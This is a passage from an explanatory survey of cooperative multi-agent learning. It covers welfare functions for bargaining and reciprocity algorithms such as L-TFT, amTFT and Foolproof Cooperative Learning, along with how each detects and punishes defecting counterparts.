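Bargaining theory offers several ways to score a pair of payoffs besides taking their total. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) adapts four of them to learning agents. Three of these use the disagreement values d₁ and d₂, which are what the players get if they fail to agree.

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier can divide their business between two contracts. If all of it goes under contract A, the manufacturer gains 8 million a year and the supplier 2 million. Under contract B, the manufacturer gains nothing and the supplier gains 6 million. Without an agreement, both gain nothing, so d₁ and d₂ are zero.

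| Welfare function | Rule for choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes | Share under contract A | Manufacturer's and supplier's gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Maximise V₁ + V₂ | 100% | 8 and 2 |
| Nash | Maximise (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂) | 75% | 6 and 3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Give each player the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had | 60% | 4.8 and 3.6 |
| Egalitarian | Maximise the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | 50% | 4 and 4 |

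All four rules are impartial, in that swapping the players' names makes no difference. They differ in whether the units matter. If the supplier started counting its gains in thousands, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would pick the same division, but the utilitarian and egalitarian rules could pick another. Those two make sense only if a unit of gain means the same for both players.

Clifton and Riché use the utilitarian function in their experiments but leave the choice of welfare function to the principals as an ethical judgement. The utilitarian function is practical because it adds the players' rewards together. Most reinforcement-learning methods require the value of a situation to equal the reward now plus the value of what comes next. The sum of two players' rewards has this property, so an agent can train on it directly. The product in the Nash function doesn't split up in this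 way, and optimising it may need new methods.

### The June 2020 construction

Clifton and Riché designed their June 2020 construction for agents that don't know their environment beforehand but can verify at every step whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. They call this ability perfect policy monitoring. (When policies are hidden, agents need statistical tests for defection instead.)

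Each agent has two learners. The cooperative learner estimates the pair of policies with the highest welfare, and the punishment learner estimates a policy that keeps the counterpart's payoff low whatever the counterpart does. Time is divided into blocks, and block b has M<sub>b</sub> steps of learning followed by N<sub>b</sub> steps of play.

1. In the learning part of a cooperative block, the agent runs the cooperative learner and follows its current estimate.
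2. In the playing part, it stops updating and plays its half of the estimated best pair.
3. Throughout the block, it computes what the counterpart should be doing under the same algorithm and compares. A single mismatch counts as a defection.
4. After a block with a defection, it spends one block learning and playing the punishment policy. Then it goes back to cooperating.

Clifton and Riché wanted the agents to be forgiving, so they didn't use permanent punishment, which would have been simpler. This makes the argument more delicate, because within a block of limited length, the learned policies are still slightly wrong and average rewards haven't yet reached their long-run values. The blocks must therefore be long enough for both errors to become small.

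The theorem assumes that some punishment policy holds the counterpart below what it would get under any welfare-optimal pair, and that both learners approach their targets at a reasonable rate. The share of time spent on learning must shrink towards zero, and so must the counterpart's ability to earn more than the punishment value during punishment. Rewards must be bounded, the distribution of states must satisfy a technical regularity condition, and the game must be ergodic. Ergodicity makes time-limited punishment and recovery possible because it ensures that no action does permanent damage. This rules out games in which one agent can bankrupt the other's principal on the first day.

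The theorem is that, under these assumptions, the pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium and welfare converges to a local optimum. The proof splits a deviating counterpart's average payoff into its cooperative payoff, error terms that vanish over time, and a penalty proportional to the share of blocks that follow a defection. Since the punishment value is below the cooperative one, more defections appear to lower the average payoff.

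This proof seems to have a gap, because it counts only the cooperative payoff for the counterpart in the block where it defects. The agent keeps cooperating until that block ends, so a counterpart can defect throughout it, take one block of punishment, and start again. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used so far and blocks of similar length, this earns 0 and −2 in turn, or −1 on average, which is no better than cooperating. But if the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 0 to 0.5, the alternating counterpart averages −0.75 and does better than it would by cooperating, even though mutual cooperation still has the highest total and punishment is still worse than cooperation.

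In this example, the problem is easily fixed by punishing each defection for two blocks, since the counterpart then averages about −1.17 and has no reason to defect. In general, punishment has to last long enough to cancel what the counterpart gained before the punishment began. The theorem doesn't include that condition.

Even with the repair, the guarantee has limits. It concerns averages over an infinite future, so an agent could lose a great deal in the early blocks and the guarantee would still hold. The optimum is only local, so a better pair of policies may exist. The agents must also know each other's rewards. Finally, the agent punishes any departure from one particular algorithm, so it would punish a counterpart that pursued the same welfare function with a different learning method.

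### Friendly rivals

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, low exploitability and high welfare are fully compatible, even when players make mistakes. Murase and Baek call a strategy a "friendly rival" if it is both a partner and a rival when errors are rare.

Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, give a short proof that two friendly rivals are in equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, suppose the second player deviates. It can't outscore the friendly rival, so V₂ ≤ V₁. No pair of payoffs adds up to more than −2, so 2V₂ ≤ V₁ + V₂ ≤ −2. Hence V₂ ≤ −1, which is what the second player was already getting, so the deviation gain is zero.

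Their best-known example, CAPRI, bases each move on the previous three rounds. Its name comes from its five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment for your own mistake, punish the other player's defection once, recover cooperation when somebody cooperates during mutual defection, and in all other cases defect.

If Bob defects by accident against Alice, she defects in the next round while he cooperates, and then both cooperate again. Each has defected once while the other cooperated, so their scores are equal. They also avoid the long cycle of retaliation that an accidental defection starts between two tit-for-tat players.

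CAPRI needs its third round of memory. Suppose Alice remembers only two rounds, and Bob defects again right after she has punished him and returned to cooperation. Her record shows that she defected and then cooperated, while Bob cooperated and then defected. She would see the same record if she had defected by mistake and Bob had just punished her for it. She would therefore accept his defection as punishment, and Bob could exploit her this way indefinitely. The few friendly rivals that need only two rounds are variants of tit-for-tat and take longer to recover from mistakes. The 2021 paper extends the rules to groups of n players, with a memory of 2n − 1 rounds.

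This result depends on the game. Never being outscored protects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the outcome with the highest total payoff gives both players the same amount. With the two contracts above, the utilitarian outcome gives one side 8 and the other 2, so a supplier's agent that refused to be outscored would block it. CAPRI also relies on the players knowing which actions count as cooperation, which a learning agent in the Coin Game has to work out.

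### Many equilibria remain

Clifton and Riché acknowledge that learning games generally have many learning equilibria, and that principals who choose independently may end up with a bad combination. Brafman and Tennenholtz note the same about their own construction, which can target any Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that always defect are in equilibrium, and results about tit-for-tat don't change that.

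A welfare function rules out the worst of these, but some policies can still tie. In the Coin Game, two paths to a coin may be equally short, and an agent that expects its counterpart to take one may treat the other as a defection. Clifton and Riché addressed this in June 2020 by training agents to choose as randomly as the welfare goal allowed, which in effect selects one of the tied policies.

Their main answer is that principals should agree before deployment on a welfare function and a class of algorithms for optimising it. They can do this without knowing the environment, because they don't have to agree on a particular outcome. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could propose the algorithms. The mediator wouldn't need the power to enforce them, because in an equilibrium each principal does best by following the proposal if the other does.

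This moves the difficulty to choosing a welfare function, because the principals' interests conflict over that choice. In the example, the manufacturer gets twice as much under the utilitarian rule as under the egalitarian one. If principals fail to agree, they may deploy agents that clash, and an agent flexible enough to avoid the clash becomes easier to exploit. Side payments can help when payoffs are in money. If the firms put everything under contract A and the manufacturer then pays the supplier 3 million, each gains 5 million, compared with 4 million under the egalitarian rule without payments.

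### An agent may misreport its rewards

Once an agent optimises both principals' payoffs, each principal has a reason to lie about its own. Suppose the firms agree on the utilitarian rule and the supplier reports three times its true payoff for every outcome. The total payoff then appears to be 8 + 6 = 14 for contract A and 18 for contract B. The firms choose B, and the supplier's true payoff is 6 instead of 2.

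That lie doesn't change the outcome under the Nash rule, which doesn't depend on units, but other lies can. If the supplier claims that contract A is worth nothing to it, the Nash rule splits the business evenly between the contracts. The supplier's true gain rises from 3 to 4, and the manufacturer's falls from 6 to 4.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that this problem has no general solution for their kind of equilibrium when players can't see each other's payoffs. Their proof uses two games that look identical to player 1. Each player chooses its first or second action, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

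| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Game G₁ | Game G₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, first | 6, 0 | 6, 9 |
| First, second | 0, 100 | 0, 1 |
| Second, first | 5, −100 | 5, 11 |
| Second, second | 1, 500 | 1, 10 |

In G₁, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose their second action, which gives them payoffs of 1 and 500. In G₂, it is for both to choose their first, which gives them 6 and 9. An efficient learning equilibrium would have to reach the corresponding outcome in each game. But player 2 can behave in G₂ exactly as it would in G₁. Player 1 can't tell the games apart, so it settles on its second action. This raises player 2's payoff from 9 to 10 and lowers player 1's from 6 to 1. Player 2 gains by deviating, so the algorithms were not in equilibrium. The false rewards in Shah and Marden's argument work in much the same way.

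Clifton and Riché (October 2020) assume that rewards are known, which they call perhaps their most restrictive assumption. To relax it, they suggest that agents could track their uncertainty about each other's rewards, or that the principals could use mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people benefit from reporting honestly. They develop neither approach, and Stastny and colleagues caution that economists have long known of obstacles to getting people to disclose their preferences honestly.

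The impossibility result covers the class of all games, so it may not hold for narrower classes. In some settings, play reveals the payoffs, as when two firms share a machine and both find out how fast it runs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that when both players always receive identical payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium exists even if each sees only its own action and payoff. The players try actions at random for long enough, and each then repeats the action it took when the best payoff first appeared.

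## How can an agent detect and punish a counterpart that stops cooperating?

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat can detect a defection by looking at the counterpart's last move. Detection is harder in most games. An agent first has to work out what cooperation would look like, and then judge whether its counterpart's behaviour differs from that by more than chance would explain. If it does, the agent has to punish for long enough that defecting leaves the counterpart no better off.

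An agent needs memory to detect and punish a counterpart that stops cooperating. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, policies that ignore the past can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat or grim trigger to sustain cooperation.

### Cooperation in the Coin Game

Many experiments on this problem use the Coin Game. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Suppose each coin is equally likely to be red or blue, and when both players chase a coin, each gets it half the time. A player can either take only coins of its own colour or chase every coin. The average payoffs per coin are as follows, with the red player's payoff first.

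| | Blue takes only blue | Blue chases everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red takes only red | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| Red chases everything | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player scores more by chasing every coin, whatever the other player does, yet both score more if each takes only its own colour than if both chase everything. But the players choose steps on a grid, and a red player that steps towards a blue coin may be going for the coin or just passing. If the blue player waits to see whether red takes the coin, it has already lost 2 points by the time it knows.

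### Charging the counterpart for its gains

In 2017 Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich extended tit-for-tat to games of this kind with an algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). Later that year, in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, they compared it with a simpler method of their own.

An amTFT agent trains two pairs of policies by self-play before deployment. In the cooperative pair, each player's reward is the sum of both players' rewards. In the selfish pair, each player gets only its own. After deployment, the agent compares every action of the counterpart with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they differ, it estimates how much the counterpart gained by deviating, either from a learned Q-function (which gives the expected future reward after each action) or by simulating the rest of the game many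 times. It adds this gain to a running debit. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays its selfish policy for enough steps to cancel the debit, then goes back to cooperating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, defecting against a cooperator adds 1 to the debit. In a round of punishment the counterpart gets at most −2 instead of −1, so one round cancels the debit and the counterpart breaks even. Punishment would have to last slightly longer to make the defection a net loss. This method doesn't penalize harmless departures from the cooperative policy, since they add nothing to the debit, but it requires the agent to know the counterpart's rewards and see its actions.

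Peysakhovich and Lerer's other method, consequentialist conditional cooperation, trains its two policies in the same way, so it uses both players' rewards during training. After deployment it needs neither the counterpart's rewards nor its actions. The agent looks only at its own average reward so far and cooperates while this is above a threshold

T = (1 − α)ρ<sub>CC</sub> + αρ<sub>CD</sub>.

Here ρ<sub>CC</sub> is the agent's long-run reward when both players cooperate, ρ<sub>CD</sub> is its reward when it cooperates with a selfish player, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is. Below the threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy. A counterpart can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

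Two long-run guarantees have been proved for a class of ergodic games. If the counterpart cooperates, both players end up with the payoff of mutual cooperation. If the counterpart keeps the agent's average payoff below a threshold T, it can't earn more than it would under mutual defection.

A counterpart can still profit by keeping the agent's average payoff just above the threshold T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 0.05, T is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−3) = −1.1. A counterpart that defects in slightly under 5% of rounds keeps the agent just above T and earns about −0.95 per round, compared with −1 from mutual cooperation, so its deviation gain is about 0.05. A smaller α would reduce this gain, but bad luck would then push the agent's average below T more often and trigger undeserved punishment.

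### What amTFT's tests measured

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the two methods on a version of the video game Pong in which a player gains 1 for scoring and loses 2 when the other player scores. Two cooperative players hit the ball gently back and forth and never score. The comparison used three criteria from the earlier work on amTFT:

- the agent's payoff in self-play;
- safety, which is the agent's payoff against a selfish policy minus what a selfish agent would get there;
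- the incentive to cooperate, which is what a counterpart earns against the agent with a cooperative policy minus what it earns with a selfish one.

| | Self-play | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperative | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Consequentialist | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |

Only the two conditional methods made cooperation the better choice for the counterpart, and the consequentialist agent, which needs less computation, did at least as well as amTFT. This changed in a riskier version of the game, where a player who conceded a point lost 20 with a probability of one in ten and nothing otherwise. The average loss was the same, but over 1,000 steps the consequentialist agent's safety fell to −12.2, and a selfish counterpart earned 5.7 more against it than a cooperative one did, because the agent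 could react only after the losses occurred. amTFT judges an action by its expected effect when the counterpart takes it, and its scores for safety (−3.1) and incentive (2.5) did not fall sharply.

amTFT's readiness to punish seems to lower its score in self-play. Two amTFT agents behave exactly like two pure cooperators unless one of them starts punishing. In the self-play column, they scored −1.6 where pure cooperators scored 0, so they probably sometimes punished each other by mistake. In the risky version, they scored −3.6.

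These criteria test only deviations by a selfish policy trained beforehand, so a positive incentive score doesn't rule out that a cleverer policy could profit by deviating. Both methods also rely on policies fixed before deployment, which makes them a poor fit for agents that learn the game as they play it.

### Learning tit-for-tat

Clifton and Riché's October 2020 algorithm, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), drops the offline stage. Both agents learn from scratch during play, so the cooperative policy keeps changing. Clifton and Riché say a counterpart defects when it departs from the current estimate of that policy.

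An L-TFT agent keeps four things up to date:

1. A cooperative network, which learns from the sum of both players' rewards.
2. A punishment network, which learns from the counterpart's reward with the sign reversed.
3. A cooperative model of the counterpart, which predicts its moves on the assumption that it is also learning to maximise the sum.
4. An unrestricted model of the counterpart, which predicts its moves from its past actions and assumes nothing about its aims.

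The networks use double deep Q-learning, a standard method in which a neural network estimates the long-run value of each action.

Even a sincere cooperator sometimes makes uncooperative moves, because it has to try actions that look worse in order to learn. L-TFT agents choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is a temperature that falls over time. If two actions differ in value by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at τ = 1 and 98% of the time at τ = 0.25. The agent estimates its counterpart's unknown starting temperature by trying several candidates and keeping the one that makes the observed moves most likely.

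At the end of each 20-step episode, the agent tests whether the cooperative model explains the counterpart's recent moves about as well as the unrestricted model. It looks up the log probability that each model gave to each move, then draws many random samples from these records with replacement, a technique called bootstrapping. For each sample, it subtracts the unrestricted model's average log probability from the cooperative model's. It takes the q-quantile of these differences, the value that a share q of them fall below, and averages it with the results from recent episodes. If this average is negative, the agent punishes the counterpart.

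A higher q makes the test more lenient. At q = 0.95, the agent punishes only when about 95% of the samples favour the unrestricted model, while at q = 0.55 slightly more than half is enough.

Suppose the cooperative model expects the counterpart to cooperate in 95% of rounds and explore in the rest, but the counterpart defects in 20% of rounds and the unrestricted model has learned this. Clifton and Riché, in their June 2020 draft, drew samples of 20 moves. With these numbers, a sample favours the unrestricted model if it contains at least three defections, and about 79% of samples do. The counterpart would fail the test at q = 0.55 or 0.75 but pass it at q = 0.95. While it passes, it averages −0.8 a round and the learner averages −1.4. If it defected in 30% of rounds, about 96% of samples would contain at least three defections, and it would fail even at q = 0.95.

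Punishment lasts one episode. To avoid endless retaliation, the punishing agent announces that it is punishing, and an L-TFT agent that receives this announcement neither punishes back nor updates its models of the counterpart. The published algorithm doesn't check whether the announcement is honest, so a counterpart could apparently announce punishment in every episode and defect freely while the L-TFT agent kept cooperating. Clifton and Riché's experiments didn't include such a counterpart.

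### L-TFT against copies and naive learners

With q = 0.95, pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate fully in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. Clifton and Riché treated action values within 0.25 of each other as equal so that the Coin Game's equally short paths would not cause false alarms. Without this tolerance, small errors in estimated value would produce large differences in action probabilities when the temperature is low.

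L-TFT detected and punished a naive selfish learner's defections, but this didn't produce cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of the June draft, both agents ended up defecting. In the Coin Game, the naive learner earned less than it would have against another naive learner, and L-TFT's own payoffs were very low. The punishment network learns only to reduce the counterpart's reward, so nothing in its training limits the harm to its own principal.

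Clifton and Riché find the low payoffs unsurprising, since the punishments that support equilibria in ordinary repeated games can also hurt both sides. But a naive learner may be unable to tell what it is being punished for. Tit-for-tat is simple to learn against because, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, only the learner's own last move matters. L-TFT's punishment depends on a statistical test of many past moves, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments the learner's policy could react only to the previous round.

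The threat of punishment may still deter principals from deploying naive learners. A principal who expects to meet L-TFT has a good reason not to deploy one, even if the learner never identifies why it does badly.

### The 4,000-step table

Clifton and Riché also let one principal choose L-TFT's cutoff q while a second chose between L-TFT and the exploiter. The exploiter simulates the test using an assumed value of q. The table's columns show the first principal's options, and its rows show the second's. Each cell gives both principals' average payoffs over 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the first principal's payoff listed first.

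| | L-TFT 0.55 | L-TFT 0.75 | L-TFT 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-TFT 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.21, −1.06 |
| L-TFT 0.75 | −0.97, −1.48 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.12, −1.10 |
| L-TFT 0.95 | −0.98, −1.38 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.11, −1.11 |
| Exploiter 0.55 | −1.03, −1.41 | −1.19, −1.11 | −1.20, −1.06 |
| Exploiter 0.75 | −1.06, −1.43 | −1.25, −1.11 | −1.27, −1.03 |
| Exploiter 0.95 | −0.91, −1.81 | −1.21, −1.35 | −1.41, −0.98 |

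The last column contains the deviation gain of 0.13 reported earlier. Against L-TFT 0.95, the matching exploiter gets −0.98, whereas a copy gets −1.11. The learner's own payoff falls from −1.11 to −1.41 when it faces the exploiter. Each payoff is an average of ten runs with a standard error of up to 0.1, so the difference between two payoffs can have a standard error of about 0.14. The exploiter's gain could therefore be chance, but the learner's loss of 0.30 is about twice that standard error and less likely to be.

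The table includes L-TFT 0.55 against L-TFT 0.95 twice, with the roles swapped. The two results should agree, so the gap between them gives a sense of the noise. The lenient agent averaged −1.38 in one set of runs and −1.21 in the other.

In those two cells, L-TFT 0.55 earned −0.98 and −1.06 against L-TFT 0.95, about as much as the purpose-built exploiter earned. L-TFT 0.55 isn't designed to exploit its counterpart, but its strict test probably led it to punish a cooperative one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1 a step while the other loses 2, and the L-TFT rules forbid the victim to retaliate. The results fit this explanation, since the lenient agent lost roughly twice as much as the strict one gained. A false alarm can therefore benefit the agent that raises it, which gives a principal a selfish reason to make its agent's test too strict.

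Both principals lose when both do this. Two L-TFT 0.55 agents earned a combined −2.48, compared with −2.22 for two L-TFT 0.95 agents. Each step in which one agent punishes a cooperator lowers the total by 1, so false alarms alone could explain the difference if they took up about an additional quarter of the game.

A strict test can also catch an exploiter built for a looser one. The exploiter built for q = 0.95 earned only −1.81 against L-TFT 0.55, because the stricter test detected its continued defections. A principal can therefore deter exploiters by keeping its cutoff unpredictable. In the table's only Nash equilibrium, the first principal does this by deploying L-TFT 0.95 with probability 0.88 and L-TFT 0.55 with probability 0.12. The second deploys L-TFT 0.55 with probability 0.88 and Exploiter 0.95 with probability 0.12. They earn −1.23 and −1.08, respectively.

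These exact probabilities are tentative. Exploiter 0.75 would earn almost exactly as much against the first principal's mixture as the two algorithms the second principal uses, so slightly different measurements could have changed the equilibrium. The more robust finding is that two copies of L-TFT 0.95 were not quite in equilibrium over this horizon, at least on the measured averages.

Over longer runs, every pairing in the table settled into mutual cooperation, with payoffs in the last ten episodes within 0.03 of −1. A likely reason is that deliberate defections can pass for exploration early in a run, but not once the temperature has fallen. If the exploiter gained nothing after the first 4,000 steps, its total gain of about 520 points would average only 0.013 a step over 40,000 steps. But those first 4,000 steps may be all that matters to a principal whose agent faces a new counterpart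 every week.

The exploiter is also rather crude. It doesn't plan ahead, so a trained exploiter might have found a larger and more lasting gain.

Clifton and Riché also reported a fair amount of tuning in the June draft. The test became unstable when the models' predictions were too confident. If a model assigns a move almost no probability and the counterpart makes it anyway, the log probability is hugely negative, and that one move can decide the test. They therefore kept the policies fairly random in the early steps.

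### How long should punishment last?

L-TFT's one-episode punishment is a fixed choice. An earlier algorithm by Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, calculates the length from what the agents have learned. Let V<sup>d</sup> be the most a player can get by defecting while everyone else cooperates, V<sup>c</sup> its payoff from cooperating, and V<sup>r</sup> its best payoff while the others retaliate. The number of retaliations is

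K = ⌈(V<sup>d</sup> − V<sup>c</sup>) / (V<sup>c</sup> − V<sup>r</sup>)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The top of the fraction is the gain from one defection and the bottom is the loss from one retaliation, so K retaliations at least cancel the gain.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, K = 1/1 = 1. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises to 0.5, K is 1.5, rounded up to 2. This is the repair that the June 2020 theorem on visible policies needed in the previous section. With K = 1, the defector only breaks even. Jacq and colleagues found in practice that adding one more retaliation made the algorithm much more robust to selfish learners.

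The formula concerns long-run averages, but counterparts that discount the future are harder to deter with short punishments. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, grim trigger sustains cooperation if players value the next round at least half as much as the current one. Tit-for-tat, which punishes for a single round, requires them to value it at least two thirds as much.

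Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL) estimates the three values by Q-learning while it plays. It works in symmetric repeated games and splits the gains by taking turns. In one variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, when one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets −3, a higher total than they would get from mutual cooperation. Players who alternate between these roles average 3.5 each.

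Jacq and colleagues prove that FCL is a learning equilibrium for this class of games. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that every player sees all actions and rewards, and that a shared random seed fixes when each player will explore. An uncooperative move at any other time is a defection, so FCL doesn't need a statistical test to detect it. FCL doesn't punish moves made during exploration, so a counterpart can defect safely then, but the gain shrinks as exploration becomes rarer.

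Two standard selfish learners, Q-learning and policy gradient, earned no more against FCL than another copy of FCL did, averaged over 20 runs. In a three-player game about sharing a cake, a Q-learner facing two FCL agents learned to take its third instead of trying to take half. Jacq and colleagues chose simple selfish learners to show FCL's robustness against defectors, and did not test anything like L-TFT's exploiter.

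### Doing without the counterpart's rewards

L-TFT and FCL both assume that each agent sees the other's rewards. Two firms negotiating a contract would rarely have this information. Later reciprocity methods relax the assumption to different degrees.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) builds retaliation into the agent's reward. The agent keeps a balance of how much the counterpart's actions have helped or harmed it. At each step, it receives a bonus equal to this balance multiplied by the estimated effect of its current action on the counterpart's return. A negative balance therefore rewards the agent for harming the counterpart, and a positive balance rewards it for helping. The agent doesn't have to decide whether the counterpart has defected, but it must estimate how its own actions affect the counterpart's return.

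In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that infers defection from its own losses. A network learns which of the counterpart's actions would hurt the agent's reward most, and the agent treats an action as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely. The agent punishes defections with a fine, which also lowers its own reward. The fine grows with the severity of the defection, and the agent punishes less often if past fines haven't reduced defections.

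In the Coin Game, agents trained together with this method stopped taking each other's coins sooner than agents trained with any of the comparison methods. When Tang and colleagues removed the network that identifies defections, the group's total reward fell from 24.6 to almost zero. They also tested a game where five players contribute to a common fund. A fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every cost to the punisher they tried, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only if that cost was at most 0.4.

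Punishing less when punishment fails saves the agent resources, but it also rewards stubbornness. In Tang and colleagues' formula, the probability of punishing equals one minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed. A counterpart that defects at a steady rate for ten periods lowers it to one in ten. Their tests wouldn't reveal this weakness because all the agents learned by the same method.

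*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses only its own reward and the actions of both players. The agent predicts how the counterpart will respond to each action available to the agent. It scores each action by using its own Q-function to add the value of the resulting pair of actions to the value that pair would have if the players swapped places. The second value stands in for the counterpart's payoff.

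Take a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with equal weight on both values. If the agent expects cooperation, cooperating scores −1 − 1 = −2 and defecting scores 0 − 3 = −3. If it expects defection, cooperating scores −3 + 0 = −3 and defecting scores −2 − 2 = −4. The agent cooperates in both cases, which is exactly the weakness of an unconditional cooperator. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting against a cooperator, the purely cooperative version averaged 0.7 against a selfish learner, which averaged 3.7. (The selfish learner used proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.)

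The full method therefore also trains a hostile policy, by subtracting the swapped value instead of adding it. To decide when to switch, the agent compares each of the counterpart's moves with what it would have done in the counterpart's position. Worse moves add the value the agent lost to a running total, and better moves reduce it. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for K steps, then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

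Against a PPO learner, the switching version raised the combined payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. It did equally well when it learned both of its policies during the same run. This is better than L-TFT achieved with its naive learner, since the selfish learner here learned to cooperate. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which part of the design was responsible.

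Morri and colleagues set the threshold and K by hand, but the condition behind FCL's formula still applies. With the payoffs used throughout, a counterpart gains 1 for each defection the threshold allows and loses 1 for each round of punishment in which both defect. If the threshold allows three defections, three rounds of punishment only cancel the gain. Morri and colleagues didn't test a counterpart that knew the threshold or K.

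Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and players can temporarily disable each other with a zap. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14, compared with 16 for a PPO learner paired with the switching agent and 18 for one paired with the purely cooperative agent, though the margins of error overlap. The switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the purely cooperative one. Zapping also hurts the punisher, because a disabled player can't clean the river that both depend on.

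Taking the counterpart's perspective also requires the two players to want similar things. Morri and colleagues tested unequal payoffs, but both players still ranked the outcomes the same way. In the earlier contract example, the manufacturer gains nothing from contract B, while the supplier gains 6 million. If the manufacturer's agent judged the supplier's position by its own values, it would wrongly conclude that the supplier gains nothing either.

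## How can an agent adapt to unknown counterparts without rewarding bullies?

Each algorithm described so far pursues one form of cooperation and punishes departures from it, which works poorly against a counterpart designed for a different form. An agent that will meet many unknown counterparts might do better by learning how each one behaves and playing the best response, but other principals can anticipate this.

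### Why best-responding invites bullies

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* uses Chicken to illustrate the problem. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row swerves | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Row drives straight | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

A learner's best response to a bully that always drives straight is to swerve and get 0.25, although each driver would get 0.625 by taking turns. But the bully's principal chose that strategy expecting the learner to swerve.

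In the learning game, suppose each principal can deploy a bully, a follower that learns the best response, or a fair leader. The fair leader lets a public coin flip decide who should swerve each round, and follows the result whatever its counterpart does. Assume that when two followers meet, one ends up always swerving, and each is equally likely to be that one. The long-run average payoffs are then as follows.

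| | Bully | Follower | Fair leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bully | 0, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.125 |
| Follower | 0.25, 1 | 0.625, 0.625 | 0.625, 0.625 |
| Fair leader | 0.125, 0.5 | 0.625, 0.625 | 0.625, 0.625 |

A principal who expects to face a follower does best with a bully, which raises its payoff from 0.625 to 1. Against a fair leader, the bully gets 1 when it is the leader's turn to swerve and 0 when they crash. It averages 0.5, so its principal would have done better with a follower or a fair leader. The table has two kinds of equilibrium in which neither principal randomises, one between a bully and a follower and the other between two fair leaders.

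A fair leader can deter bullies, but if it meets one anyway, it earns 0.125, half of what a follower would get. It is worth deploying only if other principals can learn or guess that it is being used before they choose their own algorithms.

### Manipulator and S++

Work on repeated games often divides strategies into leaders and followers. A leader sticks to a plan and makes it worthwhile for the counterpart to go along with it. Leaders and followers do well against each other, but two leaders with incompatible plans clash. An agent that doesn't know whom it will meet therefore has reason to be capable of both leading and following.

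*Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, by Powers and Shoham, presents an algorithm called Manipulator that first leads its counterpart with a generous version of a strategy called Godfather. Godfather picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security values and plays its own part. If the counterpart deviates, Godfather holds the counterpart to its security value until it returns to the plan. Meanwhile, Manipulator records what the counterpart does after each recent history. If the counterpart appears to react only to the last k rounds, Manipulator computes a best response. If Manipulator's average payoff later drops too low, it switches to the strategy that guarantees its own security value.

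Powers and Shoham prove that Manipulator gets close to the best-response payoff against any such counterpart whose policy gives every action some minimum probability, or depends only on Manipulator's own moves. The learning period grows exponentially with k. In their tests, Manipulator also earned more in self-play than the other algorithms.

S++ chooses among a larger set of ready-made strategies, called experts. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) describes how to generate these experts for any two-player repeated game. Some are leaders that punish a counterpart for profitable deviations. Others are followers, including one for each plan that a leader might try to impose. S++ keeps an aspiration level, its current estimate of the average payoff it can achieve, and considers only experts that could reach it. It follows one of these for several rounds and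 then adjusts the aspiration level towards the payoff it received.

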